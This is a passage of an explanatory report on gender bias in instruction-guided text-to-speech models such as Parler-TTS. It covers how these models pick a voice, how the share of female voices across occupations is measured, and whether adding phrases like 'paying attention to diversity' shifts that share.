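# Asking text-to-speech models for diversity: what such instructions do to gender bias

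## How a text-to-speech model chooses a voice

For a long time, text-to-speech systems took only the words to speak as text, and the voice came from a fixed list. Instruction-guided text-to-speech also takes a written description of how the voice should sound. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, call this description the style prompt and the words to speak the content prompt. A style prompt can be explicit ("speak in a cheerful boyish voice") or vague ("Act like a nurse").

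Gender bias comes in when the style prompt is vague. "Act like a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's gender, but the model still has to produce a particular voice, and Kuan and Lee found that the occupation in the prompt changes how often that voice sounds female. A simple remedy is to add a few words to the prompt, such as "paying attention to diversity", without changing the model. Whether such an instruction can work depends on how the model chooses a voice.

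### What fixes the speaker

Early neural systems learned a single speaker, while later ones learned many and let the user pick one by name or number. Companies still sell named voices. Google Cloud's text-to-speech interface lets a client leave the voice's gender "unspecified", meaning that the client has no preference. The interface also has a value for a gender-neutral voice, but Google does not yet support it. Adding an instruction to such a system cannot change the speaker, because the speaker is selected from a catalogue.

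Other systems copy the speaker from a reference recording. Many instruction-guided models need a recording as well as a style prompt, and Kuan and Lee note that the recording mostly determines who speaks. A phrase about diversity might change the delivery in these models, but it would hardly change the speaker. Kuan and Lee therefore tested only Parler-TTS, which needs no recording and was, to their knowledge, the only suitable open model. A year later, Chen, Lin and colleagues tested two more, PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct, in *The Binding Effect* (2026).

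In these models, the written description controls the voice, and it controls gender well when it states one. Lyth and King (2024), in *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations*, presented the design that Parler-TTS reproduces. They ran a gender classifier on its output and found the requested gender 94 per cent of the time. Leng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *PromptTTS 2*, reported 98 per cent for their own system. If a user has asked for a woman's voice, an added instruction can do little to change the gender, and most users would not want it to.

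When a description doesn't specify gender, the model chooses one, and an added instruction can influence that choice. Whether the same model makes this choice depends on the wording of the description. The model card for *Parler-TTS Mini v1*, the smaller version of Hugging Face's Parler-TTS, has one set of instructions for a "random voice" and another for a specific speaker, whom the user selects by including one of 34 names (such as Jon, Lea or Gary) in the description. Even the example for the random voice begins "A female speaker", so only the choice of woman is random.

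Commercial voice-design products, which build a new voice from a description, mostly encourage the customer to state a gender. Resemble AI's *How to Prompt* lists gender among the attributes to cover, with "female", "androgynous" and "non-binary" as examples, and gives no default for prompts that omit it. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Voice Design v3* suggests "male", "female" or "gender-neutral". The best evidence on what happens when the prompt omits gender comes from *The Sound of Silencing* (Ross, Markl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool the prompt "a voice that sounds" followed by one of ten adjectives, such as "competent" or "warm", and generated three voices for each. Sixty listeners from the United States and Canada then judged clips about a second long. They heard 26 of the 30 voices mostly as men's. The exceptions were the three "kind" voices and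 one of the "friendly" voices.

Three voices per adjective is a small sample, so the result for "kind" is only suggestive. The overall lean toward male voices is unlikely to be due to chance. If each voice were chosen independently, with equal odds of being male or female, 26 or more of the 30 would be male only about three times in 100,000. The product does not ask the customer to complete the description, nor does it choose male and female voices equally often.

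Two features of these products limit what an added instruction could do. First, the voice may be drawn only once. Gradium's *Voice Design* returns a few candidates, and the customer converts one into a permanent voice that then behaves like any other named voice. ElevenLabs' *Voice design* likewise offers three options. An instruction could affect the candidates, but a person chooses among them. Second, a language model may rewrite the request before the speech model receives it. *TTS Voice Design Description*, a set of instructions for such a language model, restricts the descriptions it writes to a list of permitted attributes, and the only genders on the list are male and female. If the language model writes "male", the gender is already specified when the request reaches the speech model, so a phrase about diversity would have to affect the language model's rewrite.

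### One request through Parler-TTS

The style prompt and the content prompt enter Parler-TTS by separate routes. For example, the style prompt might be "Act like a nurse" and the content prompt might be one of Kuan and Lee's neutral sentences, which starts "Have you seen my glasses?"

The style prompt goes to the text encoder, a language model called Flan-T5 that learned from written text before it became part of a speech system. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both the token and its neighbours. Adding "paying attention to diversity" therefore creates vectors for the new words and also changes the vectors for words already in the prompt, such as "nurse". *Deterministic Prompting for Speaker-Stable Low-Resource Greek TTS* (Syllas, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as frozen,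 meaning that training on speech does not change its internal settings.

No entry in these vectors is reserved for the speaker's gender. Lyth and King also didn't give their model a recording or a speaker embedding (a vector that identifies a particular voice), so only the description can specify gender, accent or style.

The content prompt's tokens instead go at the front of the sequence that the speech generator continues, much as a language model continues the opening of a sentence. At each step, the generator also draws on the style prompt through cross-attention, computing a weight for each of the encoder's vectors and mixing the vectors according to those weights. In OpenVoiceOS's *phoonnx*, a repackaging of an Indian-language relative of Parler-TTS, this happens in all 24 layers of the generator. The encoder's vectors stay the same from step to step, so any change an added instruction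 makes to them affects the whole utterance.

The generator outputs audio tokens rather than sound. These tokens are entries in the codebooks of a separate program called the Descript Audio Codec, which cuts speech into 86 frames a second and describes each frame with nine tokens. The first token roughly approximates the frame, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Five seconds of speech therefore takes 430 frames, or 3,870 tokens.

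At each step the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the sequence and affects the probabilities at the next step. Write *x* for the style prompt, *c* for the content prompt and *a*ₜ for the tokens drawn at step *t*. The probability of a complete recording is then the product of the probabilities of its steps:

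P(*a* | *x*, *c*) = ∏ₜ p(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *x*, *c*)

The voice's gender results from the sampled tokens, since this formula has no separate step for choosing it. Once the early tokens encode a low voice, tokens that continue that voice become more probable, which is why the speaker does not normally change partway through an utterance. Finally, the codec's decoder converts the tokens into a waveform, which does not affect the choice of speaker.

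PromptTTS++ encodes the style prompt with BERT and compresses it into a single vector, while VoxInstruct uses a multilingual relative of T5 to encode the style and content prompts together. In both, as in Parler-TTS, a pretrained language model processes the description first, and the speech generator works from the result.

### Why the next run brings a different speaker

A description never fully specifies a voice. Leng and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem and give the example of a prompt for a boy shouting, which many different boys' voices would fit. Their system fills in the missing details by starting from random noise, while Parler-TTS does so by drawing tokens at random. If a user runs the same request again, the first draws differ, later draws build on them, and another person seems to be talking.

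In *One voice for multiple voiceovers*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the user koplenov was splitting documents into sentences and getting a new voice for each. Another user suggested fixing the seed, the number from which the random-number generator starts, and said this would help "somewhat". With the same seed and the same request, the draws repeat, but a new sentence changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers pick out different tokens. The developers replied that they knew of the problem and would try to solve it in the next version, which came with the 34 named speakers.

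The voice can change even without random sampling. Syllas and colleagues trained a multilingual Parler-TTS further on Greek and had it always take the most probable token, yet the voice still drifted from one sentence to the next. They attribute this largely to training data in which many speakers each contributed only a little speech. The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. After the model was trained further on three and a half hours of one man's speech, listeners rated the consistency of its voice at 4.24 out of 5 when the style prompts followed a fixed formula, and at 3.56 when a language model had written them. Human recordings scored 4.30. The gap between the prompt types fell just short of statistical significance, but it is still a reason for caution about any added instruction, since rephrasing a description may change the speaker regardless of what the new words mean.

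### Diversity belongs to the set

Only a set of recordings can be diverse in gender, and Parler-TTS produces each recording separately. Each run starts from the two prompts and a fresh series of random draws, produces one voice, and carries nothing over to the next run. A casting director told to pay attention to diversity when hiring ten nurses for ten scenes of an audiobook can look at the nine already hired before choosing the tenth, but Parler-TTS can't take earlier voices into account.

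An added instruction can therefore affect gender only by changing the probability that a run produces a female voice. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues define bias in terms of this probability. They estimate it by generating many samples from a prompt and counting the share that sound female, and they expect about 0.5 from an unbiased model when the prompt gives no demographic cue. The rest of this report uses "parity" to mean a female share of 50 per cent.

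Even at parity, a small set of voices can be unbalanced by chance. If *p* is the probability of a female voice, *n* independent runs yield *np* female voices on average, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). At parity, where *p* is 0.5, a hundred runs yield fifty female voices on average, with a standard deviation of five. Three runs, the number of options ElevenLabs shows, would all produce the same gender 25 per cent of the time at parity and 73 per cent of the time if *p* were 0.9. A user who tries an added instruction twice and hears a man and a woman has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it worked.

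Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering* that most earlier techniques for controlling speech models had the simpler aim of pushing each recording towards a stated quality, such as an emotion or an accent. That can be checked one recording at a time. Calibrating the mix of male and female voices is a different task, and it does not mean making every voice androgynous. When Chen and colleagues moved four models towards parity, the proportion of recordings that their classifier labelled ambiguous barely changed, from 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. The result was a more even mix of voices that sounded clearly male or clearly female.

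### What "gender" means here, and why anyone minds

In these studies, "gender" is a binary label, male or female, that a classifier assigns to a recording based on how it sounds. Kuan and Lee say at one point that they mean biological sex, because the classifier's training data were labelled that way, but their ethics statement refers to perceived vocal characteristics. The second description fits better, since a synthetic voice has no sex or identity. Chen and colleagues accept the binary in both of their papers as a simplification that makes counting possible, and in the October paper they warn against treating the label as a judgement about anyone's identity.

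Ross and colleagues think the drawbacks of this simplification outweigh its benefits. They object to automated gender recognition, to the two-way split, and to studying gender apart from race, accent and age. They asked people instead, and gender was still prominent in the answers. In a preliminary test, 15 listeners described in their own words the speakers they imagined, and 119 of the 150 descriptions mentioned sex or gender, more than mentioned accent, age or race.

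Listeners hear synthetic voices as men's or women's, and earlier research reviewed by Ross and colleagues suggests that they apply their prejudices to them, including misogyny, even when they know the speaker is artificial. People tend to credit men with competence and women with warmth. ElevenLabs' tool followed the same pattern: listeners heard all fifteen voices described with status adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "professional", predominantly as men's. Kuan and Lee worry that skewed voices could reinforce stereotypes and affect how people see various professions. This harm is an inference from research on media stereotypes and their effects on the people stereotyped. Neither team measured whether hearing skewed synthetic voices changes what listeners believe. The inference still seems reasonable, given how many customer-service lines, lessons and videos can draw their voices from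 one model and share its biases.

Ross and colleagues distrust "debiasing" that masks a systemic bias without removing it. Their objection applies to added instructions, because even one that brought the female share to 50 per cent would leave the model just as biased for any user who didn't type it.

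## How bias and its reduction are measured

To tell whether an added instruction works, researchers have to count male and female voices and decide what mix would be unbiased. The same result can look biased by one standard and fair by another. This section describes Kuan and Lee's method in the most detail because most of the evidence in later sections comes from their experiment.

### The recordings

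Kuan and Lee wrote five templates for the style prompt, including "Act like a", "Imagine yourself as a" and "Do what a … would do", and filled each template with 109 occupations in turn. They paired every style prompt with the same ten content prompts and generated ten samples for each combination. That makes 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 samples per occupation, or 54,500 per model.

They did this for four versions of Parler-TTS. Large v1 has 2.2 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and Mini v1 has 880 million, and both were trained on 45,000 hours of speech. Mini v0.1 is the same size as Mini v1 but was trained on only 10,500 hours. Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 after further training on Expresso, a collection of expressive speech.

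Some of the 109 occupations came from WinoBias, an earlier test of gender bias in language software. The rest came from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers asked for "commonly gender-stereotyped occupations". An average over all 109 is therefore a poor guide to occupations in general. The researchers tested the added instructions on only 27 of the occupations, roughly ten associated with men and 17 with women, so an average over those would give the women's jobs more weight.

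The shares were also measured under particular sampling settings. At each step, the software considered only the 50 most probable tokens, then narrowed these to the most likely ones that together held 90 per cent of the probability. This trimming may make an already rare type of voice even rarer.

The ten content prompts are everyday sentences on topics such as traffic, a library or a garage sale. Kuan and Lee call them neutral, but two contain gendered pronouns. One begins "She picked out a perfect gift for his birthday" and the other "He promised to take his kids to the zoo". Every occupation gets the same ten sentences, so the pronouns alone can't explain why nurses and plumbers sound different, but they could shift the overall share of female voices.

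The spoken words seem to matter somewhat. With an empty style prompt, Mini v1 produced 71.4 per cent female voices, and the 95 per cent confidence interval across the ten sentences was ±9.8 points, about twice as wide as chance alone would give. The published figures are not broken down by sentence, so we can't tell whether the pronouns are responsible. *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect them, because it found that the gender suggested by the text, for example by a name, was one factor in the choice of speaker in Bark, a different speech model.

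### The classifier

Kuan and Lee used a gender classifier instead of having people listen to every recording. Burkhardt and colleagues had built the classifier on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns general features of speech from unlabelled audio. It labels each voice as female, male or child, but the child label was so rare that Kuan and Lee ignored it. They also used software to estimate emotion and speaking rate, and found no significant differences between occupations in either.

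To check the classifier, three listeners each labeled the same 400 samples, 100 chosen at random from each model. The table compares their majority label with the classifier's.

| Listeners' majority | Classifier: female | Classifier: male |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 173 | 5 |
| Male | 4 | 218 |

The classifier and the listeners agree on 391 of 400 samples, or 97.8 per cent. The nine errors nearly cancel out, so the classifier's female share differs from the listeners' by a quarter of a percentage point.

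All 400 samples came from empty style prompts, however, so the check can't show whether the classifier makes different mistakes when the model is imitating a fisherman or a nanny, whose voices might be unusually gruff or high. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues partly fill this gap. They used the same classifier on samples made from descriptions of jobs, status and personality, checked 1,330 of them by ear, and agreed with it 95 per cent of the time. That is good enough for large effects but less reassuring for a difference of two or three points, especially as they don't give the direction of the errors.

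In their October paper, Chen and colleagues handle the child label differently. They compare only the classifier's female and male scores and take the higher, so a voice that scores highest as a child's still counts as female or male.

### The control groups

Parler-TTS leans towards one gender even when the style prompt says nothing at all. Kuan and Lee therefore compare each occupation with a control group, of which they have three:

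- an empty style prompt;
- four general descriptions, such as "Act like a person" and "Act like an average person";
- ten sentences about scenery, such as one about morning dew on the grass.

The first gives what this report calls the default share. A control group also helps correct for the classifier's bias, because the same classifier labels both groups, but only if it errs equally often on each.

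*Who Gets the Mic?* estimates a default without a separate control group. It codes each female-leaning input as 1, each male-leaning input as −1 and each neutral input as 0, then fits a regression to the results. With every input at zero, the regression predicts a female share of 45.9 per cent. This estimate depends on how well the regression describes the model, whereas an empty prompt measures the default directly.

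The scenery sentences were far from neutral. Large v1 produced 37.4 per cent female voices for the one that starts "The sun set behind the mountains" and 96.6 per cent for another about a sunset, in which the clouds part to reveal orange and pink, although neither mentions a person. Averaging over ten such sentences hides these differences but doesn't remove them.

The 59-point swing between two sunset examples is another reason to be cautious about added instructions. An obvious check would be to add an irrelevant phrase of similar length and measure its effect. Kuan and Lee tested three additions, all about diversity or gender, so their results show what each wording did but not whether the effect came from its meaning or just from the extra words.

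The choice of control group can change whether an occupation appears biased towards women or men. Mini Expresso gave "fisherman" a female voice 39.1 per cent of the time. This shows a bias towards women when compared with its share for an empty prompt (20.8 per cent), but towards men when compared with its average for the scenery sentences (about 64 per cent).

### The residual

Kuan and Lee express the strength of a bias as a standardized residual, which comes from a chi-square test. The test asks what the counts would look like if the occupation made no difference, and the residual measures how far the real counts are from that:

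residual = (observed count − expected count) / √(expected count)

In Large v1, 52 of the 500 "fisherman" samples (10.4 per cent) had female voices, compared with a default share of 75.7 per cent, or about 378 out of 500. Together that makes about 430 female voices in 1,000 samples, so if the word "fisherman" had no effect, each group of 500 should contain about 215.

(52 − 215) / √215 = −11.1

The published figure is 11.1, without the minus sign. The same calculation for male voices gives (448 − 285) / √285 = 9.7. The paper's text defines the strength of a bias as the residual of the overrepresented gender, which would be 9.7 here, but the tables seem to show the larger of the two residuals, ignoring sign.

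The test sums the squares of all four residuals, two for each group, and the result is significant if a sum that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A result can therefore be significant even when an individual residual is quite small. "Engineer" in Mini v1, for example, is significant with a residual of 1.2, where 65.4 per cent of voices are female against a default of 71.4. With 109 occupations, three control groups and four models, there are 1,308 tests, and about 65 would be significant even if occupation had no effect. This is a good reason to be cautious about "engineer", though it hardly matters for "fisherman".

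Residuals are a poor guide to the size of a bias, particularly across models. For "nurse", 99.4 per cent of Large v1's voices were female, compared with 76.2 per cent of Mini v0.1's. Yet the residual is 7.5 in Large v1 and 10.8 in Mini v0.1, which suggests a stronger association in Mini v0.1. This happens because Large v1 already produces 75.7 per cent female voices by default and has little room to go higher, while Mini v0.1 starts at 12.2 per cent.

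Measured against the empty prompt, an occupation in Large v1 can score at most 7.8 for female bias and 13.8 for male bias. "Nanny" reaches the female limit, with all 500 voices female. In Mini v0.1, the limits are 14.8 for female bias and 5.5 for male bias. Kuan and Lee observe that Large v1 tends to show male bias in traditionally male jobs and that Mini v0.1 often shows stronger female bias in traditionally female ones. At least part of this contrast arises because the two models produce different gender balances with the empty prompt.

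Residuals also grow with the number of samples, because they reflect both the size of a difference and the certainty that there is one, and more data increases that certainty. Against the three control groups, "fisherman" in Large v1 scores 11.1, 22.0 and 26.6. The score more than doubles even though the groups' female shares are similar, at 75.7, 81.1 and 78.9 per cent. The groups differ in size, and the published scores fit groups of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 samples. If the third group had only 500 samples and the same female share, the last score would fall from 26.6 to 11.5.

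### Why 500 samples are worth fewer than 500

The chi-square test treats the 500 samples as independent, but they aren't, because each template accounts for 100 of them. If the wording "Do what a carpenter would do" pushes the model towards male voices more than "Act like a carpenter" does, it will shift all 100 of its samples in that direction.

In Large v1, "carpenter" has a female share of 40.8 per cent, with a published interval of ±14.7 points across the five templates. If the 500 samples were independent, the interval would be about ±4 to ±6, depending on the formula. They therefore carry about as much information as 40 to 90 independent samples, although this estimate is rough because there are only five templates. The interval for "plumber" is ±9.9. For "fisherman" it is just ±2.9, so the templates agree there.

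The scenery sentences, which don't use a template, have intervals from ±0.7 to ±5.8 in Large v1. This suggests that the extra spread for carpenters comes from the wording of the templates.

The test therefore overstates the certainty of smaller gaps, and a sixth template might give a noticeably different figure for some occupations. This doesn't cast doubt on a gap of 65 points, such as the one between "fisherman" and the default.

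In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues spread their samples more widely, taking one for each combination of ten templates and ten sentences. The result depends less on any one wording, but 100 samples leave an uncertainty of about ±10 percentage points when the share is near 50 per cent. In their October paper, they used 12,800 test prompts and estimated the uncertainty by drawing 10,000 new sets from those prompts. This only partly accounts for differences between prompts, because many of them reuse the same templates and descriptive words.

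### Three standards of fairness

"Plumber" in Large v1 came out 53 per cent female. Whether that is biased depends on what one compares it with.

Compared with the default female share of 75.7 per cent, the result for "plumber" is biased towards men, with a residual of 4.2. The word removed almost a third of the female voices. Compared with parity, the result is nearly fair, since the three-point gap is within the range of chance even if all 500 samples were independent. Compared with the real workforce, it has far too many women, since plumbing is a male-dominated trade.

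Kuan and Lee use the default share. This isolates the effect of the occupation, which is what they set out to study, but it doesn't count the model's existing lean as bias. A model that gave every person a male voice, nurses included, would produce no significant results. By this measure, an unbiased "nurse" in Mini v0.1 would have a male voice seven times out of eight, which is an odd target for a correction.

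Parity, which Chen and colleagues use, sets the same target for every model and is closer to what a listener would notice. However, it doesn't separate a model's general lean towards one gender from the effect of the particular occupation, and averaging over many prompts can hide both. In *The Binding Effect*, PromptTTS++ gave almost only female voices to ten of the 27 careers tested and almost only male voices to another eleven, but its average over all 27 was about 48 per cent female, which is close to parity.

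In their October paper, Chen and colleagues sort prompts into five groups, according to whether they describe status, career, personality or some combination. They measure how far the share of women in each group is from 50 per cent and average these distances, so that an excess of women in one group can't cancel an excess of men in another. Opposite biases within a group can still cancel, for example if prompts about nurses produce mostly women and prompts about plumbers mostly men.

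Neither team measures bias by comparing the models' output with the gender makeup of the workforce. Kuan and Lee took occupation statistics from WinoBias but don't report workforce shares, and Chen and colleagues chose to sort occupations by what the models produced instead of by outside demographics. A workforce standard has some appeal for anyone who wants a realistic crowd scene, but it would require choosing a country and a year, and it would build existing inequalities into the target.

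Parity seems the most natural test for an instruction that asks for "diversity", because the user presumably wants a mix of voices rather than a return to a default of 76 or 12 per cent. The default share is still useful, since it shows how much of the imbalance the occupation caused. When an instruction moves an occupation's share past parity or the default, it is important to say which, because a shift from 60 to 45 per cent in Large v1 would cross parity while moving further from the default.

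Gender parity is only part of what "diversity" might mean. A set of 100 voices could be half female and still consist of fifty different men and one woman repeated fifty times. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined the variety of voices within each gender in seven models, including Large v1 and Mini v1. They took equal treatment to mean that asking repeatedly for a woman should yield as wide a range of voices as asking repeatedly for a man.

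The main measure, the Vendi Score, compares every recording in a set with every other and converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct voices. The score is 1 if all recordings sound like the same speaker, and equals the number of recordings if no two are alike. In five of the seven models, the women's voices were substantially less varied than the men's. The widest gap was in Qwen3-TTS, which scored 28.1 for men and 16.6 for women. These models nearly always produced the requested gender, so a count of male and female voices would not have shown the problem.

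### Log-odds

A difference in percentage points has a weakness of its own. Moving from 50 to 55 per cent female changes the balance only a little, while moving from 94 to 99 per cent removes five of every six remaining male voices. Log-odds take this into account. If *P* is the female share, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The result is zero when half the voices are female, positive when more than half are, and negative when fewer than half are. A female share of 75 per cent gives 1.10 and a female share of 25 per cent gives −1.10.

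For "nurse", the three ways of measuring the change from the default don't agree on which model has the stronger association:

| | Large v1 | Mini v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default share (% female) | 75.7 | 12.2 |
| "Nurse" (% female) | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| Change in percentage points | 23.7 | 64.0 |
| Residual | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| Change in log-odds | 3.97 | 3.14 |

Large v1 comes out ahead on log-odds, but log-odds become unstable near 0 and 100 per cent. The figure for Large v1 rests on three male voices out of 500. With two, the change would be 4.38, and with none it would be infinite. Chen and colleagues appear to handle this by treating shares of 0 and 100 per cent as 1 and 99, since 4.60, the natural logarithm of 99, recurs in their results for prompts that never produced a female voice.

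They use log-odds to study combinations of cues, such as a nurse who is also reckless. They reason that if two cues act independently, the log-odds for the combination should equal the sum of the log-odds for each cue alone, and that any difference is an interaction.

The reasoning holds only for a model whose default is at parity. Suppose a model's default is 75.7 per cent, or log-odds of 1.14, and neither of two cues has any effect. The log-odds are then 1.14 with either cue or both, but the two single-cue values sum to 2.27. Because the formula counts the default twice, it gives an interaction of −1.14 where there is none. The largest interactions that Chen and colleagues found are several times this size, so the flaw doesn't account for them, but it makes the smaller ones hard to interpret for Parler-TTS.

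### The mitigation score

To measure the effect of an added instruction, Kuan and Lee extend the chi-square test to three groups: the control group, the original prompt, and the prompt with the instruction added. They now take the expected counts from the average of all three, then compare the residuals before and after the instruction is added. According to the paper, a positive difference means the bias has decreased, and a negative difference means it has increased.

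For example, when Mini v0.1 generated 500 samples of "nurse" with each type of prompt, the empty prompt gave 61 female voices, the original prompts gave 381, and the prompts with "paying attention to diversity" gave 308. In total, 750 of the 1,500 voices were female, so the expected number in each group is 250 if the prompt made no difference.

Before: (381 − 250) / √250 = 8.29

After: (308 − 250) / √250 = 3.67

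Difference: 8.29 − 3.67 = 4.62

The female share fell from 76.2 to 61.6 per cent, which is closer to both the default of 12.2 per cent and parity. By the paper's rule, the score should be positive, but the table lists it as −4.62.

Other jobs associated with women show the same pattern. The female share for "nanny" in the same model fell from 68.0 to 51.2 per cent, almost to parity, but the score is −5.68. For "editor" in Large v1, the share rose from 95.8 to 99.0 per cent, away from both the default and parity, but the score is 0.76, which is meant to indicate an improvement. The sign is correct for "barber" in Large v1, where the original prompt produced too few women. The simplest explanation is that the score is positive when the female share rises and negative when it falls. That matches the stated rule only for occupations that start out with fewer women than the control group.

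Kuan and Lee do not report this; it comes from a recalculation using the published percentages, and it concerns the numbers printed in the preprint. The tables also colour decreases in bias green and increases red, and these colours may be right where the signs are wrong. The version published in April 2025 with NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, may also differ. Both the colours and that version are worth checking against the percentages before using the scores.

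When the instruction appears to reverse a bias, Kuan and Lee add the two residuals instead of subtracting them. But they measure the direction from the average of the three groups, not from parity or the default share, so a bias that has only shrunk can be scored as a reversal. With the diversity instruction, "fisherman" in Large v1 rose from 10.4 to 45.8 per cent female. That is still below parity and far below the default of 75.7, so by either standard the lean towards men shrank without reversing. But 45.8 is just above the three-group average of 44.0, and the printed score of 10.64 is the sum that the paper uses for a reversal.

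When the groups are of equal size, an instruction counts as a reversal once it closes more than half the gap between the original share and the default. A correction that landed exactly on the default share would therefore always count as a reversal. A bias that gets stronger can also be misclassified this way. "HR professional" in Mini v1 started at 78.6 per cent female, already above the default of 71.4, and rose to 86.8, yet its score of 2.14 fits the formula for a reversal.

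For these reasons, the later sections give female shares before and after each instruction instead of mitigation scores. The tables for the added instructions don't show the uncertainty in these shares. If all samples were independent, two shares near 50 per cent would have to differ by about six points, and two near 99 per cent by little more than one point, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Samples that share a template tend to be correlated, so the real thresholds may be higher.

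## What occupations do to the voice before any correction

### The defaults

With an empty style prompt, two of the models that Kuan and Lee tested, Large v1 and Mini v1, lean strongly towards women. The other two, Mini v0.1 and Mini Expresso, lean even more strongly towards men.

The obvious suspect is the training audio, but its gender balance doesn't match the defaults.

| | Female speech (hours) | Male speech (hours) | Women's share of hours (%) | Default share (% female) |
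|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | 19,110 | 24,390 | 44 | 75.7 |
| Mini v1 | 19,110 | 24,390 | 44 | 71.4 |
| Mini v0.1 | 4,680 | 5,880 | 44 | 12.2 |
| Mini Expresso | 4,680 | 5,880 | 44 | 20.8 |

Men supply most of the training speech for all four models, in nearly the same proportion. If the models copied their data, all four defaults would be close to 44 per cent. Mini v1 and Mini v0.1 make the cleanest comparison because they have the same number of parameters and almost the same gender mix in training. Their defaults are still 59 percentage points apart.

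Women account for 44 per cent of the data for the v1 models but only 31 per cent for Mini v0.1 if we count recordings instead of hours. This is consistent with Mini v0.1's lean towards men, but it can't explain why the v1 models lean towards women. The count also looks doubtful, because it implies that the men's recordings for Mini v0.1 last under eight seconds on average, while the women's last over 13 and both sexes' recordings in the larger dataset last about 14.

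An empty prompt may also be a strange input for a model trained on recordings paired with descriptions. In Large v1 it produced slower speech, at 8.9 phonemes (individual speech sounds) per second, compared with about 12 for other prompts. The emotion software labelled 43 per cent of the empty-prompt recordings as sad, against 31 per cent for "person" prompts such as "Act like a person". The default share may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats people in general.

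The "person" prompts show how sensitive the models are to wording that has nothing to do with gender:

| Person described | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 92.6 | 57.4 | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| ordinary person | 72.4 | 81.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| average person | 79.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |
| regular person | 80.4 | 76.2 | 9.0 | 49.1 |

Adding "ordinary" lowered the female share by 20 points in Large v1 and raised it by 24 in Mini v1. The drop in Large v1 is uncertain because the result for "ordinary person" varied a lot between templates (±14.7 points). The rise in Mini v1 is much more certain, with intervals of ±5.3 and ±2.5 points.

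The female share varied across the scenery sentences in every model, from 37.4 to 96.6 per cent in Large v1, 74.8 to 93.0 in Mini v1, 7.6 to 34.2 in Mini v0.1 and 31.6 to 89.3 in Mini Expresso. The effect of a given sentence also differed between models: the one about morning dew produced Mini Expresso's highest female share, 89.3 per cent, but Large v1's second lowest, 59.1. It is hard to see how a social stereotype would explain this, so some of what looks like occupational bias may also be an arbitrary response to wording. A pattern that recurs across models is therefore better evidence of a stereotype than a striking figure from one model.

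### Six occupations in four models

Such a pattern does exist. The table gives the female share for six occupations, with 95 per cent intervals across the five templates.

| | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 10.4 ± 2.9 | 50.4 ± 3.9 | 15.4 ± 3.4 | 39.1 ± 7.7 |
| Plumber | 53.0 ± 9.9 | 63.6 ± 2.4 | 13.4 ± 2.7 | 43.8 ± 7.5 |
| Manager | 61.2 ± 12.0 | 64.0 ± 4.8 | 17.8 ± 4.6 | 46.6 ± 12.6 |
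| Teacher | 95.0 ± 3.1 | 90.6 ± 2.1 | 28.4 ± 6.9 | 70.4 ± 9.8 |
| Nurse | 99.4 ± 0.7 | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 76.2 ± 7.4 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |
| Midwife | 99.4 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 1.3 | 86.6 ± 5.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

Every model puts fishermen, plumbers and managers at the low end, teachers in the middle, and nurses and midwives at the top. The gap between "fisherman" and "nurse" is 89 points in Large v1, 49 in Mini v1, 61 in Mini v0.1 and 58 in Mini Expresso. Differences between templates are far too small to explain these gaps.

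Ranking occupations by how often they get a woman's voice gives the same order in each model, but the percentages differ. A teacher has a woman's voice 95 per cent of the time in Large v1 and 28 per cent in Mini v0.1. In both models, the word "teacher" makes a woman's voice more likely than it is by default, but compared with an even split, women's voices are overrepresented among teachers in Large v1 and underrepresented in Mini v0.1.

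This holds across the whole list. Kuan and Lee report 109 occupations, but their tables contain 104, and the higher figure seems to include the empty prompt and the four "person" prompts. In Large v1, only four occupations fall below parity: fisherman, butcher, barber and carpenter. In Mini v1, only "soldier" does, at 45.2 per cent. In Mini v0.1, by contrast, only 12 occupations are above parity. Mini Expresso is the most evenly divided, with 37 below and 67 above.

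An instruction that only made female voices more likely would therefore bring most occupations in Mini v0.1 closer to parity but move nearly all occupations in the v1 models further from it. To bring every occupation in Large v1 to parity, an instruction would have to make female voices more likely for fishermen and less likely for nurses.

The default is an especially awkward reference point for Mini Expresso. All 104 occupations have a higher female share than the empty prompt, with even the lowest, "banker", at 28.1 per cent against a default of 20.8. Almost any description probably moves this model away from the mostly male voices it produces without one, since all ten scenery sentences also raised the female share. Comparing occupations with the default therefore makes the model look biased towards women in every job.

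In Mini v0.1, the jobs associated with men hardly change the share of female voices. "Fisherman", "plumber" and "manager" are all within six points of the default of 12.2 per cent. The share had room to fall, since "ordinary person" lowered it to 3.6 per cent. In Large v1, "fisherman" lowers the log-odds of a female voice by 3.29. An equal shift in Mini v0.1 would leave a female share of about 0.5 per cent, but the actual figure is 15.4. Mini v0.1 therefore seems to associate midwifery with women but to respond little to fishing, whereas Large v1 responds strongly to both.

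The wording of the template matters most for "manager", which has the widest intervals, at about ±12 points in both Large v1 and Mini Expresso. The intervals for "nurse" are narrow in three of the models, partly because a share close to 100 per cent has little room to vary. In Mini v0.1, where the share for "nurse" is well below 100 per cent, the spoken sentence also made a difference, with an interval of ±8.7 points across the ten content prompts, about twice what chance alone would give.

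### Jobs that break the stereotype

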